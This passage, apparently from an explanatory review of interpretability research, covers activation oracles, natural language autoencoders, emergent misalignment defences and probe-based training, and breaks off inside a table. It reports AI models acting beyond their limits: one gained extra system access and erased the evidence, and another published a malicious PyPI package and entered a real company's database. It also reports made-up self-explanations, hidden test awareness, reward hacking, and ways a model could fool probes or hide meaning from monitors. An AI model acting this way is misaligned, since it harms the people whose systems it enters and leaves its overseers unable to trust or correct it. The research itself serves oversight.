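One test looked at false explanations that a model gives for its own answers. Llama couldn't name the 9,973rd prime number, but it answered correctly when the prompt included a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When the researchers asked whether it had used a shortcut, its replies tended to describe a clever but made-up piece of mathematics. The decoder's answers revealed the hint much more often than Llama's own did. The decoder did best when the researchers bypassed the encoder and gave it the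 raw activations, which more than tripled its success on one type of jailbreak. But bypassing the encoder also removes the short list of concepts that people need to check the decoder's answers.

Huang and colleagues tried such a check on refusals. Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is usually the user's safety, but legal liability appeared in the decoder's output about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a label that included legal contexts. This is weak evidence, because the requests were for things like robbing a bank, and a legal concept might be active whether or not liability motivated the refusal. The evidence is better for Llama's mistake of treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Times and dates appeared in the decoder's output in about 30% of such cases, date concepts were among the most active in over 90%, and earlier researchers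 had corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates.

The encoder's concepts became easier to interpret with more training data, but the gains began to level off at around 100 million tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders with 50 active items overtook the encoder. One possible reason is that training objectives of this kind are too easy, so the encoder learns too little from them.

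### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as part of a prompt and answer any question about them, with no list of concepts in between. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples, which combined questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and the task of predicting the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

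The oracles outperformed the best earlier white-box method on the secret-keeping models from the auditing games, although they had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. They named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the earlier method, and identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. In another test, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people. Given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, oracles for the open models could state a fact such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies.

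These tests help to rule out text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the text that the model was reading and answers from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that on some tasks, a model does as well when given the original text as when given the activations. Text inversion can't explain success when the text doesn't contain the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a clear example from a related method, which produced three different explanations when three models with different secret words were given the same prompt. But text inversion remains a problem in other tests, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists it as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

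Oracles also guess when they can't read the answer from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question shifted their own oracles' scores by around 10%. When they asked one oracle about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The question may also suggest the reply. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle may say "yes" only because that would be plausible.

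### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes its account without a question. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short pieces of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows:

1. They run the model under study on some text and record the activation at one layer and one token.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
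3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a list of numbers of the same length as the activation.
4. The squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation is the error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to reduce it, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that lead to a smaller one.

The reconstruction error does not penalise unreadable descriptions, and in early runs the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagines what a model would be thinking at a given point in a text. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's descriptions close to this style.

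The measure of an NLA's success is the share of variance it explains. If guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 70%. NLAs for three Claude models started at about 30–40% and reached 60–80%. Their descriptions also became more useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behaviour, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these questions, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing one NLA with another.

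### What NLAs contributed to the audits

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. An auditor using an activation oracle would have struggled to think of the right question, because nobody knew that the model was inferring the user's native language.

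In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which don't use the NLA, showed the same thing. The NLA mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

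The most consequential use was measuring evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. The rate in real conversations was under 1%.

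These percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. Checking 50 tokens per response also magnifies small errors, since a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. Comparisons are more informative. Measured awareness rose when researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness, fell when they steered against it, and tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a feature for artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the NLA detects something that separates tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that it is detecting a belief about being tested.

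In the auditing game described earlier, NLAs helped some agents discover that the model was exploiting reward models, even when the agents had no access to its training data. This result is harder to generalise because an auditor of an unfamiliar system wouldn't know which layer the NLA should read. The NLA in the game read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. The explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

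The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly learned from the invented Oxford documents. When an activation was related to their topic, the verbaliser may have added some of that knowledge itself. The clue would still be useful to an auditor, who could not be sure that the audited model was representing reward models at that moment. NLAs mostly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found.

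Anthropic has continued to use the method in audits and now bases some production monitors on tools that turn activations into text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The NLA's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

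### How much of the text is invented

NLAs make many false statements. When a text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA called him Kristopher Ellis and then offered two more names. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of their assertions. Yet a reader given only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

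Both findings make sense given how the verbaliser learns. If it names the wrong king from the right dynasty, the reconstructor can still work out roughly where the activation lies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true, so the researchers advise readers to trust themes over details and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

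More training doesn't stop NLAs from making claims that the text doesn't support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of such claims, while Lek and colleagues, who retrained NLAs for three open models, found that they increased as reconstruction improved. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily wrong about the model, because the model's activations could represent something the text doesn't mention. But nobody can check such claims against the text, and they are the ones auditors most want to rely on.

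### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

Šekrst and Geld give an example of the underlying difficulty. Suppose an NLA produces two statements about an activation, that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first statement may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the second adds nothing, deleting it or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would barely change the score. The score depends on whether a description identifies the activation, and a description can do that while being wrong about what the activation does.

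Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score can show that people will understand a verbaliser's text correctly. If the verbaliser swapped the words "rewarded" and "penalised", and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, the rebuilt activations and their scores would stay the same, but a human reader would learn the opposite of the truth.

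Such a complete swap of meanings is unlikely in practice, because training starts from ordinary English. Subtler codes are possible, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for them by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a paraphrase would preserve a consistent swap of meanings, so this test can't rule one out. Denamganaï tried a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser. It did as well as the original reconstructor for an NLA on a Qwen model but worse for one on a Gemma model, which suggests that the Gemma NLA's descriptions relied partly on conventions specific to its own verbaliser and reconstructor.

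Private conventions don't account for most of the trouble. Denamganaï took nearly 100 conversations for each model, wrote a true account of each, and altered one or two claims to make false versions. A language model then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Its gain is the improvement over its score with shuffled evidence, divided by the improvement needed to reach a perfect score of 1. If it scored 0.40 with shuffled evidence and 0.47 with real evidence, the gain would be 0.07/0.60, or about 12%.

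| What the judge read | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92–100% |
| NLA descriptions | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| An activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| The words the activation would produce if it came from the last layer | At most 7% |

The descriptions were good enough to show which conversation an activation came from, but not to tell a true account from a similar false one. Since an NLA is arguably unnecessary for facts that are in the conversation, Denamganaï also tested something the conversation doesn't reveal, namely whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe could find this in the activations of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

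This result helps interpret two others. In the earlier study of prompt edits, where tools for reading activations gave agents no advantage, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLA outputs usually mentioned both the edited element and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Results on Bazzani and Mossing's own test of whether a hint influenced an answer barely improved with better NLAs, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe shows that, for at least one kind of hint, the activations do contain this information and the verbaliser leaves it out.

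### Independent checks and better training

Researchers can partly test these descriptions by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Opus planning the end of a rhyme. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. This could make Opus end the line with "mouse" or "house", but it worked only about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but its user asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number. This is stronger evidence, because the edit didn't mention the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model held a belief about rewards or simply responded as it would to a different instruction.

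Šekrst and Geld point out that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals or strategic deception, which NLAs are supposed to catch. This is a serious limitation, but the language-switching case shows a way around it. The description suggested a cause outside the network, so the researchers could look for the faulty training examples even if some of its statements about the model's thoughts were wrong.

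Training can also discourage false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could verify against the text and a penalty for false ones. Applying these throughout training made the descriptions vague, so they used them only for a short final phase. Accuracy improved substantially, with little harm to other abilities except detecting injected concepts. But the judge can't check claims about the model's processing, and readers who see fewer obvious mistakes may trust those claims more without having more reason to.

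They also let the NLA read many layers and earlier tokens, which should reduce the problem of choosing the right layer. With more training, every ability they tested improved at first, but the NLA later got worse at identifying a text's historical period and the model's method on mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Lek and colleagues changed the objective to reward a description for narrowing down the whole range of activations that could fit it, not just for leading to one good guess. This kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

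Another approach is to describe what changed between two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version that kept a word secret. The NLA's description of the difference revealed the word for most of the secret-keeping models.

Compute limits all of these methods. Describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. A capable model may also learn more from reading the transcript than from reading the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the essay, but Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than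 Qwen did with either.

### Agents as researchers, and the work left to people

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, University of Oxford, January 2026) sets out a research agenda in which explanations should lead to repairs. Suppose a doctor doubts a model's diagnosis and asks for the reason. An AI agent forms hypotheses about the model's internals, tests them, and explains the result in medical terms. If the doctor finds a mistake, the agent locates the components responsible, compares ways of editing them, makes a permanent change and checks for side effects. Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, and regards oracles and concept decoders as useful parts of such a system.

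The agenda is a proposal, and one of its examples shows how hard the last step could be. A doctor's patient has a cough and breathlessness after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. Barez's imagined system reports that the model neglected jet lag and offers to steer it towards that diagnosis in similar cases. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, so a faithful explanation could lead to a permanent edit that endangers later patients. Somebody would have to check the doctor's correction as well as the agent's work.

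Agents can already do much of the experimental work. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviours and investigates each with 5 to 15 experiments, for $1–2 per behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and the error fell to 1 in 30. These experiments change only the prompt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes agents with a tool for copying activations from one prompt into another, so agents can investigate a model's internals in the same way.

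Karvonen and colleagues also used an agent when they got their negative result on tools for reading activations. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool and found no configuration that helped. This work is routine but valuable, because a critic would first ask whether the researchers had used the tools properly.

People still decide which questions are worth answering. In this system, an AI model flags behaviour as unexpected, but the researchers chose the conversations it reads and how large a change counts as an effect. They also had AI judges exclude unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Excluding such cases is sensible when the aim is to test explanations, but someone worried about unpredictable agents might want to study them.

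Validation is easier to delegate when an experiment has a measurable outcome. Karvonen and colleagues don't assume that an agent's written explanation is true, but they can rerun the edited prompt and count the results. Claims about internal states still need human judgement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded 186 NLA descriptions by hand and agreed with their automatic grader 97% of the time on whether a description referred to a test. This shows that the grader's labels match human judgement, but not whether the descriptions are true of the model. They also had to decide what counts as success on the auditing benchmark, and changed the marking scheme to credit evidence from a model's internals.

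The end-to-end essay also suggests automating part of this. An assistant would be rewarded for how well people perform when they use its answers, with a language model taking the place of the people. If the model is easier to convince than a careful researcher, the assistant will learn to give answers that convince the model, whether or not they are correct. Researchers would therefore need to keep testing some of the answers themselves, on questions where an experiment can prove the assistant wrong.

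## Using interpretability to shape training

When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, interpretability helped Anthropic's researchers trace the problem to faulty training examples. The usual remedy is to correct the data and train again. Some researchers want to go further and use interpretability during training to control what a model learns from the data it has.

The fullest statement of this idea is Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, in which Thomas McGrath calls the approach intentional design. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this approach, since it sells an interpretability product called Silico and has described its platform as a "model design environment".

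McGrath's example is a set of texts in which someone does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics and also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training takes both lessons or neither. Intentional design would separate them in three steps:

1. Researchers work out which features an example would strengthen. At each token, McGrath multiplies a sparse autoencoder feature's activation by the inner product of its direction with the gradient, which shows how changing the activations would change the model's error. He then averages over the text. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the gradient is (2, 1) and the activation is 1.5, the token's score is 1.5 × 2 = 3.
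2. A person, or a language model with written principles, reads the features' labels and decides which lessons to discard.
3. A training algorithm applies the remaining lessons.

The last step is difficult. McGrath warns that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because training on the same data still reinforces pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. He recommends not fighting gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce error. He writes that suitable algorithms exist, but he reports no results for the pirate example and concedes that developers could solve that problem with better data.

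### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have tested related methods on a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training spreads to general behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the measured rate depends heavily on the questions, with 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the implied intent mattered more than the code.

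One explanation is that the model already represents a malicious or reckless persona, and training strengthens it because that is an easy way to fit the data. Nadaf extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding them to the original model's activations raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

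Intentional design also requires researchers to predict what an example will teach, and Nadaf's results are mixed. The direction of the first training step predicted fairly well which test questions would later shift towards misaligned answers, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. But a step on harmless chat pointed towards misalignment slightly more than a step on insecure code did, so a developer who relied on that measure alone would have flagged the wrong dataset.

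### Removing a concept or supplying it

A simplified case shows how two of the methods work. Suppose the training data reward a model for making its medical answers 4 points worse. Training can strengthen a general bad persona by *p*, or a bad habit confined to medicine by *n*. Medical answers get 2*p* + *n* points worse, and all other answers get 2*p* points worse. Because *p* affects medical answers twice as strongly as *n* does, each training step changes *p* twice as much. Training ends at *p* = 1.6 and *n* = 0.8, so the other answers become 3.2 points worse.

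Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted direction from the activations throughout training. Changing *p* then no longer reduces the error, so training has to raise *n* to 4 instead. Researchers stop the ablation once training ends.

Preventative steering, from Chen and colleagues in the same year, instead adds the unwanted persona direction during training. Adding 2 units of it already makes medical answers 4 points worse, and the model has nothing left to learn. Researchers remove the direction after training.

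| During training | *p* learned | *n* learned | Medical answers worse by | Other answers worse by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Persona ablated | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Persona added (2 units) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persona subtracted (1 unit) | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6 | 4.8 |

The last row shows why subtracting a bad trait during training can backfire. The model compensates by learning more of the trait, which remains when the subtraction stops.

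### What the experiments found

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The effect was larger in Nadaf's similar experiment on bad advice, where ablating the persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while ablating random directions left it at 27.5%.

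However, Nadaf's model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. Part of the drop is due to the measurement, because Nadaf used the same alignment ratings for both scores. But giving reckless advice in one field may also be part of the reckless persona, in which case there is no separate habit like *n* for training to strengthen.

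CAFT also requires researchers to identify the unwanted concept beforehand. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes finding the concept's direction from the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, without labelled examples. The method then alters the gradients instead of the activations, so the model can still use the concept where it helps. The choice of direction probably matters a great deal. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the gradients, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the intervention.

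Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared preventative steering with other defences. They calculated the vector *e* by subtracting a model's average activations under a "helpful" system prompt from those under an "evil" one. During training, they replaced each activation *h* at one layer with

*h* + α*e*

where α sets the strength. One alternative was to add 5% more training data. They chose examples of good behaviour that deliberately misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, and left out refusals.

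The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B, first on general questions and then on questions from the same field as its training data. A selective defence should lower the first percentage and preserve the second.

| Harmful training data | No defence | Preventative steering | Selected extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
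| Medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Steering reduced general misalignment by 96.6% on average, slightly more than the 94.3% from extra data. But steering suppressed much of the narrow behaviour in three of the four fields, as expected from the simplified case, while the extra data left that behaviour almost unchanged. These figures come from single runs, so the small gap between the averages means little.

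Kaczér and colleagues found that steering did no harm when they fine-tuned models on example answers to harmless tasks, such as questions in Faroese, but that it hurt a small model's performance in reinforcement learning. Without steering, training raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, accuracy ended at 66% or 38%, depending on the vector's strength. In reinforcement learning a model practises on its own answers, and the vector probably made those answers worse. Mixing in ordinary safe examples instead left accuracy at 91%. Kaczér and colleagues concluded that carefully selected data is currently the best defence.

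Drake and Eberstadt tested the subtraction in the last row of the simplified case. They trained all the weights of two Qwen models on bad medical advice while steering them away from the misaligned persona. Misalignment rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Steering with random directions of the same length didn't increase it. The result held in all three training runs at each size, so it is good evidence that the sign of an intervention matters.

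They also found that the 32-billion-parameter model barely became misaligned when they trained all its weights on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 0.3%, against 3.4% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Changing the training method was a sufficient defence for that dataset, without interpretability, but not for bad medical advice.

### Training against an internal signal

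The main objection to this agenda is that training against an internal signal may remove the signal and leave the behaviour. Suppose developers have a probe for deception and penalise the model whenever the probe fires. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model honest, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the probe misses it. The second change may be much smaller, and it would leave developers with a deceptive model that the probe no longer detects.

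McGrath accepts that this happens in naive versions, where the training algorithm calculates how to change the model's activations to lower the probe's reading. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations (statements that a model invents), the probe instead read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, and its outputs served as rewards for reinforcement learning. The model in training could change those activations only by writing different text, which removes the easiest way to fool the probe. According to McGrath, the method kept reducing hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and the probe still worked on the trained model.

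This is encouraging, but a model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy represents as true. Hallucination is a fairly easy test because people can check the facts independently, but nobody has an equally good check for a hidden goal. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result.

Researchers can test whether an intervention removed a tendency or only hid it. Nadaf edited the persona directions out of a model's weights after training, then added the persona back to its activations in increasing doses. The edited model became misaligned at the same dose as the unedited model, so the edit had removed very little. Researchers could use the same test to detect a training method that only suppresses a trait.

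Developers also hope to use interpretability to check finished models, but a tool that has helped to shape a model is no longer an independent check on it. McGrath suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. Sparse autoencoders take little compute, so they would suit training, while activation oracles and investigating agents could examine the finished model at length. He calls this solution hypothetical and notes that tools built on the same assumptions may fail together. For example, if two tools each miss 10% of bad models, the second catches 90% of those the first misses when their failures are independent, but none when both miss the same models.

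### A milestone, and what developers do now

McGrath proposes judging progress by whether interpretability tools can make training produce the desired results. Good data can do that too, so the agenda needs a harder milestone. Researchers would state in advance which lesson a model should take from a dataset and which it should ignore, then achieve this without changing the data. They would have to beat a team that had the same computing power and could improve the data. Google DeepMind's team likewise expects new methods to beat simple baselines. A tool not used in training should also still be able to detect the unwanted trait. Preventative steering comes close on general misalignment, but it does worse than selected data on narrow learning and in reinforcement learning.

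Some of Goodfire's own successes come from improving the data. Ai2, the research institute that makes the open Olmo models, described one in September 2026. Before a full training run, Goodfire predicted what a set of preferred and rejected answers would teach Olmo. It traced part of an increase in compliance with harmful requests to examples whose preferred answer complied with such a request, and tested targeted changes. It also found that training would make Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond, which nobody would have thought to test for. This work is useful, but better data also strengthens the baseline that intentional design has to beat.

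Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) applies a similar approach to reinforcement learning. The researchers found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, and built probes that caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed. They suggest pausing a run when a probe fires, or repairing the tasks that encourage cheating. Both options put less direct pressure on the probe's signal than penalising the model would. Goodfire is still researching how to stop models from learning to cheat.

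No frontier developer appears to have announced that it trains its released models with CAFT or preventative steering. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that uses activation probes as its first layer, but the system monitors models and does not control what they learn.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, gives Goodfire a role inside the company as one of four outside assessors, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the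 extra help but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had earlier considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The terms would allow Goodfire's findings to influence how OpenAI trains its models, but they don't specify whether OpenAI will change the data, the rewards or the learning algorithm. If Goodfire's tools help shape a model, someone else will need to check the result with different tools.

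## Anthropic: from complete explanation to near-term safety work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wanted interpretability to be an independent check on finished models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he compared the goal to a very precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. A developer would scan a model, fix any problems it found, and scan again. He wanted the scan to be likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and gaps in the model's abilities.

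Amodei was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected the full scan to take longer, and would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). The 2027 goal was presumably less ambitious, but the essay doesn't specify how.

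The full scan was a long way off in 2025. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, while Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. They had also traced only a small number of the expected millions of circuits.

### What would show that the goal was met

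We can't know whether interpretability detects most problems without knowing how many there are, including those nobody has found. Auditing games avoid this difficulty because the red team knows which problems it planted, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

For natural problems, a developer could estimate the share that interpretability finds by comparing its results with those of another method. Suppose that over a year interpretability finds 24 problems in a company's models, behavioural testing finds 20, and 12 are found by both. Interpretability then found 12 of the 20 problems that behavioural testing found, or 60%. If the two methods succeed independently, interpretability probably found about 60% of all problems, so there were about 40 in total. But a problem that is obvious in a model's behaviour is probably also easier to find in its activations, because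 researchers know which inputs to examine. In that case, there are more than 40 problems and interpretability found less than 60% of them.

The developer would also have to set a limit on false alarms and decide whether "most" refers to the number of problems or their severity. A method that found 30 stylistic quirks but missed one tendency to attack outside computers would do well on a simple count. Interpretability should get credit only for problems it found before another method pointed to them.

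Reusing the scan can make its results less reliable. Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the data that machine-learning researchers hold back from training so that they can check the result. He advised developers to be very hesitant about training production models on the output of interpretability tools, and to avoid consulting the tools too often during one production run. Suppose a scan misses 10% of bad versions of a model, and a developer keeps adjusting the model and rescanning it. If no adjustment fixes the problem and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer would then release a bad model that had passed the scan, even though they never trained against the scan directly.

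Amodei argued against requiring such scans by law, partly because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. It was similarly unclear what Anthropic would have to do to meet its own goal.

### The update of December 2026

In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey describes the interpretability team's old aim as reverse-engineering models completely, component by component. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction, which doesn't require listing every component.

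One of the new directions is monitoring for misalignment that does not show in a model's answer or written reasoning. Another is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, as the team did when it traced Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples.

The team also continues to do basic science on how models think and how they generalise from their training. In a small example from *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number later in the network changes when an earlier number changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, and a few noisy positions can distort the average. If one entry is 2.0, 2.2 and −6 at three positions, the average is −0.6, but without the −6 it is 2.1.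 The improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and learns how to weight the groups, which mostly means discarding those that give poor readings.

An example in Amodei's essay shows how this differs from the old aim. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together lead to the answer, Austin. A lens might reveal that the model represents Texas at an intermediate layer, while a circuit would also explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

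### Why the team changed direction

One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve problems this way may still write down most of what matters. But developers can no longer assume that a model must write out its reasoning to do something difficult, so an overseer who relies on reading it has less protection than before.

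The team also needs to investigate real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. Developers want to know what the model was "thinking", or what in the situation led it to act, and they have to explain the answer to the public. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

The remaining reason is that, according to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved tractable.

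### Did Claude Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

The most detailed investigation so far concerns Claude Mythos 5, which broke into a real company's database during a test of its hacking skills. The task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. The prompt ruled out internet access, but a configuration error let the model reach the internet. It found that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It then set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

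This took more than a thousand actions, mostly to find an email address or phone number that PyPI would accept. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to check new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

In its chain of thought, the model mostly described the internet as simulated. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, then that it was fairly confident this was a simulation.

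Anthropic at first took such statements at face value. Its report of 30 July 2026 attributed the attack to the model's mistaken belief that its targets were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment, the company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own words. By then, its researchers had tested those words with several methods, most of them black-box. Some tests used resampling, in which researchers edit the record of a run and let the model continue from that point.

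| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
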